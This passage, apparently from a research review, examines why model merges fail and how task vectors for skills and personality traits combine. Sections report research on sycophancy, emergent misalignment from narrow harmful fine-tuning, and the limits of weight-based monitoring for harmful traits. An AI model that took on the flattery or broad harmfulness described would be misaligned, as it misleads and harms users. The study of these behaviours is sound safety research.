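| Disagreement relative to size | 0.08 |
| Share of the variance due to opposite signs | 0.25 |

The first three measures include the merge coefficient. Both measures of size separated every failure from every harmless merge, but the variance score did not. This result was found only in hindsight, because the advance predictions used the variance score. The two measures of disagreement ignore the overall size of the changes. Failed merges tended to disagree less, so high disagreement was a misleading sign of failure.

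The failed merge that Lee and colleagues studied most closely was of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 maths and code specialists. Plain averaging scored 49.5, while the base model scored 68.0. The two specialists' changes had the same sign on 58% of weights, which is more than chance and matches the previous section's formula for their cosine of 0.26. Lee and colleagues also merged two to eight specialists that they had trained with one gentle recipe. Across these merges, the share of variance from opposite signs rose from 0.34 to 0.70, yet every merge stayed within a point of the base model.

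Adding a general instruction specialist to the maths and code merge made the merge harmless, with an average of 68.6. The rule that shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest is probably the reason, because the score fell a hundredfold.

The variance score missed two failures in which the specialists largely agreed. One was a merge of the code specialist with its instruction-tuned version. Their task vectors mostly overlap, so the variance is small even though the average change is large. The merge scored 39.3, while the code specialist alone scored 64.8. A clash between two tasks is unlikely to explain this drop. The merge roughly applies half of one specialist's MLP changes without its attention changes, and the two sets of changes may work only together and at full strength, which would be interaction within a single task vector.

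### Does the repair restore the skills?

Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM, which averages the task vectors and then shrinks the result. In each layer, they calculate a threshold from the standard deviation σ of the changes across specialists and the number of weights n:

threshold = σ√(2 ln n)

They move every averaged change towards zero by this threshold and set to zero any that would cross zero. In a layer with 100 million weights, the threshold is about six times σ, so very few changes remain. They lower the threshold where necessary to keep about 0.1% of the changes in each matrix.

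PRISM raised the score of the failed maths and code merge from 49.5 to 67.8. For all five failures that the variance score detected, PRISM brought the average to within about half a point of the base model. It didn't repair the other two failures, because it leaves the average unchanged when little of the variance comes from opposite signs.

The repair works mainly by making the change very small. PRISM's final change is 2.2% as long as the plain average, and when Lee and colleagues scaled the plain average down to the same length, the merge scored 68.1. The variance formula also had less influence than it seems, because the rule that keeps 0.1% of the changes set the threshold in every layer of this merge.

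If a merged model only matches its base, the merge did no damage but may have added nothing. On a set of competition maths problems, the maths specialist scored 53.6%, the base model 38.2% and the PRISM merge 30.2%. PRISM did better in one set of coding tests, scoring 65.9% on HumanEval, compared with 62.8% for the base and 62.2% for the plain average of equal length. HumanEval has 164 problems, so PRISM's lead over the base is about five problems.

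### Shared directions inside a layer

Counting signs treats each weight separately, but a layer's weights work together as a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits a change to a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to one direction u in the layer's output, with strength s. On this account, merging works less well when the fine-tuned models use overlapping directions.

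Suppose task 1's change is a single part, uvᵀ, and task 2's is another, pqᵀ, with all four vectors of length 1. On the input v, the merged layer adds

u + (q·v)p

If q·v is 0.8, then 80% of task 2's change also acts on task 1's input. Within one layer this is a side effect, since task 2's vector would cause it even if added alone. The ordinary cosine between the two matrices can fail to reflect this effect, because it equals (u·p)(v·q), which is zero when the output directions are perpendicular, however much the input directions overlap.

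Crisostomi argues that gradients tend to concentrate in a few directions and that task vectors therefore do too. TSV-Merge builds on this idea by making the fine-tuned models' main directions perpendicular before merging.

*Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (Wang, Zou and Li, 2026) compares fine-tuned models along one shared set of directions. All the models changed by similar amounts along most directions, but one or a few models accounted for most of the change along the rest. The tenth of directions with the most uneven change across models accounted for 53% of the total size of the changes in one layer of a Llama model and 77% in one layer of an image model.

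The CUSD method merges the common parts Cᵢ with an existing method and adds the task-dominated parts Rᵢ with a separate coefficient β. It improved 42 of 44 combinations of base model and merging method. On the smallest CLIP model, it raised task arithmetic's normalised accuracy from 71.8% to 85.0%. On models that generate text, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.3.

This is good evidence that different directions need different treatment, but weaker evidence that clashing directions cause merges to fail. For task arithmetic, CUSD gives

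λ(C₁ + C₂ + …) + β(R₁ + R₂ + …)

When β equals λ, this is ordinary task arithmetic, so the whole improvement comes from scaling the two groups differently, which also changes the length of the step. Wang and colleagues kept the existing methods at their published or default settings, so a better λ might have produced part of the gain.

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept only the eight strongest singular directions in each matrix of the maths and code task vectors. These reduced task vectors disagreed more than the full ones, but the average merge score rose from 49.5 to 65.1. Much of the damage must have depended on the many weaker directions, which a clash between the strongest ones would not predict.

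*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) found that the angles between adapters, small sets of additional weights similar to LoRA, were poor predictors of how well the adapters combined. Each adapter was trained on a separate subject. Averaging the directions of the adapters' changes separately from their lengths only matched plain averaging on combinations of two or three subjects from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

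This result hardly tests the account based on singular directions. The geometric method treats each adapter's change as one long vector and never separates the directions inside a layer. If the changes have equal lengths, both methods produce averages that point in the same direction. The merged Llama models also answered only about 0.5% of questions correctly and the merged Mistral models about 1.2%, scores too low to reveal much about which method is better. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the adapters interfere through shared non-linear representations, but didn't measure those representations.

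### The interaction regrows

Zhu measured the interaction at each layer of a model, not only in the output, by applying the interaction formula from the first section to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

In the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 69% of the interaction in a typical layer's output came from earlier layers, and the layer itself produced the rest. Each later layer amplified the interaction it received by about 8%.

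Zhu then subtracted the interaction from the merged model's hidden state at one of its 28 layers and let the remaining layers run. By the end, the interaction had returned to 100% of its usual size after removal at layer 3, 99% after removal at layer 8, 94% at layer 14, and 84% at layer 20. It also returned in almost the same direction.

The two-layer network that outputs (1 + a)(1 + b)x, from the section on adding behaviours, shows how this can happen. One task vector changes a in the first layer, and the other changes b in the second. After the first layer, the merged model has the same state as the model with only the first vector, so there is no interaction to remove. The second layer then creates the interaction by multiplying the changed state by its own changed weight. In a deeper network, removing the interaction early leaves both sets of weight changes in the later layers, and these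 produce the interaction again.

Removal therefore affected the output only at a late layer. For code with safety, it barely changed the interaction ratio at layers 3 and 8 but reduced it by 56% at layer 25. For code with maths, removal at layer 25 slightly increased the ratio. Random changes of the same size made the interaction worse, so the direction of the change also mattered.

### Removing the interaction doesn't repair the merge

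Merging two specialists with a coefficient of 1 hardly harmed performance in these tests, so there was nothing to repair. To produce a clear failure, Zhu added six task vectors, each with a coefficient of 1.5. The code specialists in the three training runs had scored between 89% and 92%, but the merged models scored 40%, 19% and 67%.

Removing the whole interaction near the end of the network did not change any of the three code scores. In a version with 7 billion weights, three specialists and a coefficient of 2, removing it recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

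These experiments changed the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt, so the interaction could have returned with each new token. Zhu therefore repeated the smaller experiment, this time replacing the merged state at every token, at up to three late layers, with the base state plus the six separate changes. The three models still scored only 25% to 39%. One recovered about a quarter of the score it had lost, and the other two got worse.

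The separate changes were therefore enough to keep the models failing, even without the interaction in those layers. The likely cause is the accumulated side effects of the other five vectors, together with the large coefficient.

The evidence against interaction is incomplete. A few layers run after the last correction and could recreate some of the interaction. Correcting only a quarter of the interaction raised the code score in all three runs, but the gains varied widely and another measure of performance got worse. Removing the interaction at layer 8 recovered about 30% of the loss in two of the three runs but made the third much worse. Zhu had not predicted either result, and neither has a clear explanation.

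Zhu compared four merging methods on the same failed merges. The table gives averages over the three runs. The last column is the average distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the specialists.

| Method | Code score | Interaction ratio | Distance from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 84% | 93% | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 73% | 77% | 31.2 |
| DARE | 18% | 68% | 44.7 |
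| Plain addition | 42% | 64% | 38.1 |

The distance ranks the methods perfectly, while TIES has both the highest interaction ratio and the best code score. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because each method has its own additive prediction. When Zhu used the same prediction for all four methods, the ratios became almost identical and didn't show which method was best. In the larger model's worst merge, the distance again ranked the methods correctly on both maths and coding tests.

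Four methods are too few for a precise comparison. TIES and trimming shorten the weight changes, so the distance could be another measure of step length. The distance can be measured only after merging, so it can help diagnose a failure but not predict one.

### Why the prompt format changes the ratio

The specialists' training template lowers the interaction ratio by moving the output further from the base model, not by shrinking the interaction. Zhu found that the template increased the new interaction inside the layers by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8.

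Two other instruction templates also lowered the ratio, while ChatML and ordinary text of similar length did not. The drop therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt looks like the specialists' training examples, not on its length or on simply having a chat format.

The effect depends on the number of task vectors. In the template, the interaction ratio was 0.3% with two vectors, 20% with four and 82% with six. The interaction grew 111-fold, while the ratio's denominator, the movement away from the base, stayed almost constant. A template can therefore make a merge of two specialists look additive but show a large interaction in a merge of six.

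### Two kinds of failure

Cao and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Zhu all found that measures of conflict between weights are poor predictors of whether a merge will fail. In Zhu's test on new pairs of tasks, the cosine between task vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the interaction ratio. All three studies suggest that what each task vector does by itself is a better predictor, whether measured by the size of its weight changes, the hidden states it produces, or the performance that remains without interaction.

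Cao and colleagues judge failure by comparing a merged model with its specialists, whereas Lee and colleagues compare it with the base model. A merge that left the base model unchanged would be harmless by Lee's standard, but by Cao's it would fail on any task that the base model does badly. The failures could also have opposite causes. The fragile GLUE tasks may have failed because averaging applied too little of their task vectors, whereas the maths and code merge failed because the step was too long. A larger coefficient might help the GLUE tasks but would make the maths and code merge much worse.

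The coefficient is therefore the first thing to test. If the GLUE tasks recover when their task vectors get more weight, dilution explains their losses. If they don't recover, and the separate specialists have strong side effects on them, the tasks interfere with one another.

A second experiment could compare the predictors after giving all the task vectors the same length and coefficient. If size determines whether a merge fails, the distance between hidden states and the overlap between singular directions should then lose most of their predictive power. The distance between hidden states should still identify the bad merges if incompatible representations matter. To test singular directions decisively, the experiment would compare merges whose steps have the same length but whose input directions overlap by different amounts.

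In either experiment, researchers could separate side effects from interaction only if they also ran each task vector alone on every task, at the coefficient used in the merge. They could then add up the separate changes in the output and check whether the sum is enough to make the model fail. Zhu's results suggest that it would be in a merge of six vectors with a coefficient of 1.5, but nobody has shown this for the milder merges people use in practice.

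## Do trained-in dispositions combine like skills?

Scaling one trait's task vector reliably strengthens or weakens the trait, and two traits usually combine roughly as intended. Control gets weaker with five traits, but the experiments don't show how much of the loss comes from interaction. One clearer cause is that task vectors for different traits, and even for opposite traits, can contain many of the same changes, which accumulate when the vectors are added.

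Dispositions are harder to combine than skills because they can affect a model's reply to almost any request, which rules out weight disentanglement. Zhu and colleagues found that code and safety specialists interacted, and the safety specialist's caution was already close to a disposition because it isn't confined to one kind of prompt.

Side effects are then almost unavoidable, but they can be corrected if the effects add. Suppose one vector raises extraversion by 2 points and agreeableness by 1, while another raises extraversion by 1 and agreeableness by 2. To gain 3 points of extraversion without changing agreeableness, we can apply the first vector with a coefficient of 2 and the second with −1. Extraversion changes by 4 − 1 = 3 and agreeableness by 2 − 2 = 0. Each additional trait adds an equation. Interaction between the vectors would make this calculation wrong, so it matters more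 here than side effects do.

### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, used the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on dialogues showing a high or low level of one trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten conditions. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gave ten personality vectors.

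Each model answered the 44 items of a standard personality questionnaire, posed as interview questions, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human judges. The table gives the Llama model's scores after adding or subtracting one vector at full strength.

| Trait | Base | Add high | Add low | Subtract high | Subtract low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
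| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues varied the coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that it had a correlation above 0.9 with the trait score, but the effect wasn't always proportional. The low-agreeableness vector lowered the score by 2.91 points at a coefficient of 1. Doubling the coefficient lowered it by at most another 0.2 or so, because the lowest possible score is 1. The text kept changing, though. At 1.0 the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it, and at 2.0 it called the reader a pawn to use and discard.

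The vectors also worked on other models built from the same Llama base. Adding the high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score of a model trained to play Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9, and that of a Korean model from 3.15 to 4.44. The effect of personality varies with the input, and on school maths problems the personality models' hidden states barely differed from the base model's.

Subtraction was less successful. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raises the score, but the last column of the table is below the base score for every trait. On average, subtracting the high-trait vector lowered the score by 1.44 points and subtracting the low-trait vector lowered it by 0.55. We can read this as a drop of about 1 point from subtracting either vector, with the trait's direction adding about 0.45 points to the drop for the high vector and taking about 0.45 off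 for the low one. After subtraction, the models tended to answer that an AI has no feelings. Both vectors evidently also encoded a tendency to talk like a person, and subtracting either one removed some of it.

### What a contrast cancels

Contrastive weight steering tries to remove these shared changes. It takes two copies of a model, fine-tunes one towards a trait and the other towards its opposite, and subtracts one set of weights from the other. Call the two task vectors τ₊ and τ₋, and split each into a shared part s and a part specific to its own training:

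τ₊ = s + d₊ and τ₋ = s + d₋

The steering vector is

w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋ = d₊ − d₋

The base weights cancel, and so does everything that both copies learned, such as the format, usual length and topics of the training answers. For example, if τ₊ = (2, 1) and τ₋ = (2, −1), then w = τ₊ − τ₋ = (0, 2), and adding ½w applies the trait at full strength without the shared change. Subtracting τ₋ alone would apply (−2, 1), which also reverses the shared change.

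Anything that differs between the two sets of answers remains in the contrast. If the flattering answers are also longer, w will include a change towards longer answers. Random variation between training runs also remains. If the trait-specific parts are exact opposites, the contrast doubles their length and so quadruples their squared length, while the squared length of independent noise only doubles. The contrast therefore removes s and doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in squared length.

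Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, had already contrasted models trained on opposite writing styles. *Persona Cartography* (2026) builds the contrast into training instead. It uses LoRA to train an amplifier and a suppressor for each Big Five trait, beginning with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Training increases

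[log p(y₊) − log p₀(y₊)] − [log p(y₋) − log p₀(y₋)]

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, and p₀ the probability before training. Making both answers more likely by the same factor changes nothing, so there is no reward for learning what they have in common.

The results fit this reasoning. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 across their ten vectors. In *Persona Cartography*, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor. This cleaner opposition appeared when another model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers.

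Some shared change still remained. A control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone changed how often the Llama model wrongly apologised after a user objected, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. The developers also found a direction that separated the base model from all ten adapters. When they moved the adapters along it to try to improve them, the traits disappeared. A trait may therefore depend on some of the shared changes. If so, s and d interact within a single task vector, and cancelling s would also weaken the effect of d.

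### Steering flattery, and spotting a trait in training

Contrastive weight steering starts by instructing a model to show a trait or its opposite while answering simple questions. The answers, without the instruction, are then used for fine-tuning. The result was compared with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs.

The main test was of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. On questions unlike the training data, activation steering had surprisingly little effect. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what an answer said rather than its tone. The result was similar for models trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. Weight steering made these models less likely to agree when tested with a user who was always wrong.

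The developers also tried to restore refusals in a model trained to answer every maths question. They had only blatantly harmful requests to train on, and tested the model on harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these problems, but activation steering did not. Mixing refusals into the original training data also generalised surprisingly well, so a developer who controls that data may not need weight arithmetic.

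The evidence on side effects is weaker because the developers checked for them only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to longer answers. They also tried only one main form of activation steering. These experiments show that a contrast can be a good direction for one trait, but they don't test whether two such directions add.

The same vectors can help monitor training. A higher cosine similarity between w and a fine-tuning run's task vector suggests that the model is acquiring the trait, even if nobody has found a prompt that reveals it. With a vector for malicious behaviour, this comparison identified most of the fine-tuning runs on data that causes broad misalignment, with a few odd exceptions. But the method can detect only traits that someone has deliberately trained into a model, and a model could also reach a harmful decision through reasoning that doesn't show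 up in its weights in this way.

### Two traits at once

In *Persona Cartography*, adding a conscientiousness-suppressing adapter and an extraversion-amplifying adapter together to a Llama model changed each trait about as much as its adapter did alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Varying the openness and neuroticism adapters together, including at negative coefficients, gave fairly independent control of those two traits. The paper describes combinations of adapters as approximately additive across six models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

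One useful combination may be less additive. Increasing agreeableness made the Llama model comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. Increasing conscientiousness barely affected its responses to harmless requests. With both adapters, suitably scaled, the model complied with fewer harmful requests and refused few additional harmless ones. This could be a helpful interaction, or the agreeableness adapter may have been scaled lower in the combination.

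*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour with activation steering. For most traits, the score rose almost linearly with the coefficient, and adding vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. But addition is simpler in activation steering, because both vectors are added at one layer, where the hidden state becomes exactly h + αv₁ + βv₂, and only the later layers can make them interact. Task vectors change weights throughout the network, and those changes multiply one another.

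### Five traits at once

Sun and colleagues merged five personality vectors at a time, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. They gave every vector in a merge the same coefficient and tried four coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4, which made 128 models. The table shows the average correlation between a trait's coefficient and its score.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
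| Describing the traits in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation from above 0.9 to 0.58 to interference between overlapping vectors, but the two figures aren't comparable. The single-trait experiment used a wider range of coefficients, up to 2.0, and narrowing the range lowers a correlation. If we count low-trait vectors as negative coefficients, the standard deviation of the coefficients is 1.20 in the single-trait experiment and 0.27 in the merges. With the same slope and the same scatter around the line, a correlation of 0.95 in the single-trait experiment would fall to 0.57 in the merges.

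This calculation is rough because trait scores flatten out at large coefficients. The slope near zero is therefore probably steeper than average, and some of the loss of control may be real. Side effects could explain that loss without any interaction between the vectors, because the other four vectors also change a trait's score, in different directions in different mixtures.

DARE helped, but Sun and colleagues chose its drop rate using the same kind of correlation they report. TIES made no difference on Llama and did much worse on Qwen2.5, so resolving sign conflicts was not enough to restore control.

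Because the trait vectors overlap, merging several of them mostly strengthens what they have in common. Suppose all five have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.3. The shared part then makes up 30% of each vector's squared length. In the sum, the shared parts line up and contribute 5² × 0.3 = 7.5 to the squared length, while the five separate parts contribute only 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, so the shared part makes up 68% of the total.

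This may explain where the merges began to fail. The strength of the shared part in a merge is the sum of the coefficients. Single vectors did not noticeably harm instruction following at coefficients up to 2.0, the highest tested, but merges of five vectors did harm it once their coefficients added up to more than 2.0. *Persona Cartography* reports a similar limit for five adapters on the same Llama model, though its adapters have a different scale and the damage varied widely between combinations.

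### Do harmful specialists change the same weights?

Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Several studies suggest that different narrow datasets produce this broad disposition through some of the same weights.

Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that different narrow tasks change overlapping sets of directions in the weights (cited in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this idea by deleting weights associated with misalignment in one area before fine-tuning the model on harmful examples from another. This often reduced the broad misalignment, and the model kept most of its general abilities.

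*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to misalignment in three separately trained versions of a small Qwen2.5 model. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version. Two versions could change the same head in different ways, but activations from one version could also partly replace another's at those heads.

If the vectors of two harmful specialists have a shared part m and separate parts e₁ and e₂, their average is m + ½(e₁ + e₂). Averaging would therefore preserve m, and with it the broad misalignment, in full, while weakening what each model learned from its narrow task. Subtracting one vector from the other would cancel m. Both predictions are based on the overlap and assume that m has the same effect whatever it is combined with.

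### Blocking a persona in activations and in weights

Nadaf looked for the source of emergent misalignment in an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a cautious one. For each of four subjects, Nadaf extracted four main directions from the differences in the model's hidden states. These directions overlapped between subjects far more than expected by chance.

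Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking these persona directions, either by removing them from the hidden states as the model ran or by removing them from the gradient. The second method kept training from changing the weights that write to the hidden states along those directions.

| Directions blocked during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Narrow lesson learned |
|---|---|---|
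| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona, in activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random, in activations | 27.5% | not reported |
| None (comparison for the gradient test) | 26.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona, in the weight gradient | 26.6% | 0.819 |

Why might blocking the gradient do nothing? Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and p is a persona direction. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, and it changes the input by δ because earlier layers have changed too. The layer's output along p then changes by

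pᵀWδ + pᵀΔW(x + δ)

Blocking the gradient makes the second term zero but does not remove the first, because earlier layers can still learn to produce an input that the original weights turn into the reckless persona. Removing p from the hidden state eliminates both terms.

The two results are hard to compare directly because Nadaf trained seven kinds of weight matrix in the activation experiment and only two in the gradient experiment. Blocking the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson at all, so it may have removed the ability to represent a bad adviser rather than misalignment in particular. Both results also come from a single model.

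The null result for the gradient is also compatible with the evidence for shared weight directions. Nadaf took the blocked directions from activations and translated them into weights. In a separate test on a misaligned model, the translated persona component made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning change, so subtracting it removed little of that change. When Nadaf instead took directions from the weight changes of misaligned models and blocked fine-tuning along them, a measure of broad misalignment fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. That result is only borderline significant, but it suggests looking for a disposition's weight directions in trained weights, as contrastive weight steering does.

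### Trading one preference against another

Reinforcement learning can also train dispositions, by rewarding answers that score well for some quality. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model for each reward, all from the same starting weights, and then mixed them:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ = θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ₁ + λτ₂

A user who cares more about the second quality can choose a larger λ without further training. The coefficients add up to 1, so raising the weight of one disposition lowers the weight of the other, and the method never applies both at full strength.

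Rame and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. For news summaries, they trained one specialist on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy. Mixtures of the two scored above the straight line between the specialists, and traced nearly the same curve as models trained separately on each weighting of the rewards. On a measure where lower is better, the mixtures scored 0.367 on news summaries and the separately trained models 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the mixtures did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. Averages of four assistant models and of five image-captioning models also gave good compromises.

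A score above the line isn't evidence of additivity. If the rewards changed in proportion to the weights, every mixture would lie exactly on the line. Suppose a model has one weight w and the two rewards are −(w − 1)² and −(w + 1)². The specialists, at w = 1 and w = −1, each score 0 on their own reward and −4 on the other. The mixture halfway between them, at w = 0, scores −1 on both, which is better than the specialists' average of −2. The advantage comes from curvature, because each specialist's last steps gain little on its own reward and lose a lot on the other. Rame and colleagues' proof assumes quadratic rewards of this general kind. In several of their language tasks, both reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, so the rewards conflicted much less than flattery and bluntness do.

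Later methods change how the specialist models are trained or how they are combined. *Merge and Guide* (2025) shows that merging models trained on single rewards can miss the best compromise. It finds that training each model on a mixture, such as 60% of one reward and 40% of the other, can help because the models then start closer to the compromises users want. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) notes that earlier soups don't adapt fully to the prompt, and mixes the specialists' hidden states in proportions that depend on both the prompt and the user's preferences. *MAPES* (2026) criticizes TIES and DARE for relying mainly on the size of weight changes, and instead weights the changes by how much they improve each preference.

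Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, merged models that were much more similar to each other. They trained models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness at six settings, merged adjacent pairs to reach the settings in between, and compared the merges with models trained directly for those settings. Merging helped but didn't consistently match direct training. They merged the LoRA adapters tensor by tensor, which averages the thin matrices instead of their products. This adds the cross terms described in the first section, which could account for some of the shortfall.

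Tsoi and Dönmez also show that some conflicts are in the preferences themselves. In one set of human ratings, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both qualities at every setting. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and no setting improved both. On a set rated by GPT-4, low disagreement did not predict success, largely because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers that lowered their scores. A change in length can therefore look like a conflict between two dispositions.

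### One trait, two traits and many

There is good evidence that a larger coefficient on a single trait's vector produces more of that trait, up to about twice the strength of the original fine-tuning. The evidence doesn't show that the effect is proportional, and proportionality wouldn't be visible on questionnaires with a top and a bottom score even if it existed. When two trait vectors are combined, additivity is a reasonable first approximation for the traits they target. It is less reliable for everything else they change, so unwelcome surprises would be most likely there.

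Nadaf's merge of four adapters, each trained on bad advice in a different subject, is the closest thing to a direct test with more vectors. Nadaf measured how much the merge raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A single adapter raised it by roughly 118 units, so four should have raised it by about 470 if their effects added. The merge raised it by 115.6, and three of the four adapters each raised it by more than that on their own.

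This is very far from additive, but it may be weak evidence about misalignment. One adapter already brought the measure close to its limit, and training on a mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Most of the shift in the measure must come from changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause, much like the shared part of the personality vectors.

Sun and colleagues have already built the models needed for a better test. Their 40 single-vector models include every coefficient used in the five-trait merges, but each was scored only on its own trait. Scoring each model on all five traits would give an additive prediction for all 128 merges and separate the side effects from the interaction.

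## What does interference reveal about how skills are stored?

Interference alone reveals very little about where a network stores its skills. Two task vectors can add almost perfectly even when one of them contains no skill, and they can damage each other's tasks even when they change none of the same weights. Experiments that delete, restore or amplify particular weights are better evidence, but most of them only show where a behaviour can be controlled, and the network may compute it somewhere else.

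### From interference to storage

Whether two task vectors add cleanly or interfere does not establish whether the network keeps the two skills in separate places or in the same place. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026) combined a task vector for number theory with one for counting and probability. At half strength, the counting vector reduced the gain on number theory. At full strength, the gain disappeared, and accuracy on algebra was about 50%, compared with 61.3% for the base model. The paper concludes that the two vectors occupy partly overlapping regions of the weights. But the counting vector's own side effects could produce the same scores, as could moving the weights too far, and neither explanation requires the skills to share any weights.

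The other half of the argument fails for the random vectors Zhu and colleagues tested. These vectors store nothing, but they added almost perfectly to code vectors.

### The same weights, different inputs

Task vectors can interact even when they change different layers. In the earlier two-layer network that outputs (1 + a)(1 + b)x, they interact because the second layer multiplies the first layer's output. Nor do two vectors have to interact just because they change the same weights, if their tasks' inputs differ.

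In a simple example, a one-layer network computes h = a·p + b·q from an input (p, q) and outputs h². The base weights (a, b) are (2, 1), and the task vectors are τ₁ = (0.5, 0.5) and τ₂ = (0.5, −0.5). Both vectors change both weights, and they change b in opposite directions. Task 1's input is (1, 1) and task 2's is (1, −1).

| Input | Base | τ₁ alone | τ₂ alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
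| Task 1, (1, 1) | 9 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| Task 2, (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither task, (1, 0) | 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9 | 0.5 |

Each vector's two changes cancel on the other task's input, so the vectors have no side effects and do not interact there. Both vectors affect the output for (1, 0), an input that belongs to neither task, and they interact on it.

### Separate weights can interfere

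Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test on a real network in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*. They randomly divided a CLIP model's weights into eight equal groups and trained each of the eight image specialists by changing only its own group. No two tasks could change the same weight, so sign conflicts were impossible.

| Training | Specialists | Merged model | Normalised accuracy |
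|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Separate weights | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

Keeping the weights apart made almost no difference to how much the merge lost. The base model scored about 48%, so the two merges kept roughly 52% and 49% of their specialists' improvement. Separating the weights is a cleaner test of sign conflict than DARE, which reduces the overlap between vectors but adds random variation. Wang and colleagues suggest that changes made for other tasks disturb the features a task relies on. Their experiment doesn't measure how much of the disturbance is side effect and how much is interaction.

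### Shared weights can stay out of each other's way

By contrast, TaLoS, the sparse fine-tuning method of Iurada and colleagues, trains low-sensitivity weights that are largely the same for every task, so the specialists' changes fall on many of the same weights. Most of these weights are in the parts of the attention layers that determine which positions in the input to combine. LoTA, an existing method, instead selects weights specific to each task. The table compares the accuracy of merged models after each kind of training.

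| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoTA | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest CLIP | 71.3% | 64.9% | 79.7% |
| Largest CLIP | 86.1% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| T5-large | 75.4% | 75.8% | 79.1% |

For the smallest CLIP model, the average specialist scored about 87% with LoTA and 88% with TaLoS, calculated by dividing merged accuracy by normalised accuracy, so the 15-point gap between the merged models arose mostly in merging. Negation gave a similar result. Subtracting a TaLoS vector lowered accuracy on the target task to 11.0%, compared with 21.1% for LoTA, while ImageNet accuracy was almost the same for both.

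TaLoS keeps tasks separate without needing a different set of weights for each one, because the weights it trains have little influence on other tasks' outputs. LoTA, which uses task-specific weights, slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning on the two larger models, so that approach can work, but it doesn't guarantee that tasks stay separate.

Measures of overlap between whole task vectors are also poor guides to interference. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) merged pairs of specialists for six image tasks. The loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.12 with the cosine between the task vectors. It had a correlation of 0.75 with a forecast based on the outputs of the specialist that received the other vector. To forecast the effect of adding ατ₂ to specialist 1, the method uses the gradient at that specialist's weights. That gradient is approximately g + Hτ₁, where g and H are the gradient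 and Hessian at the base model, so the forecast is approximately

α(τ₂·g + τ₁ᵀHτ₂)

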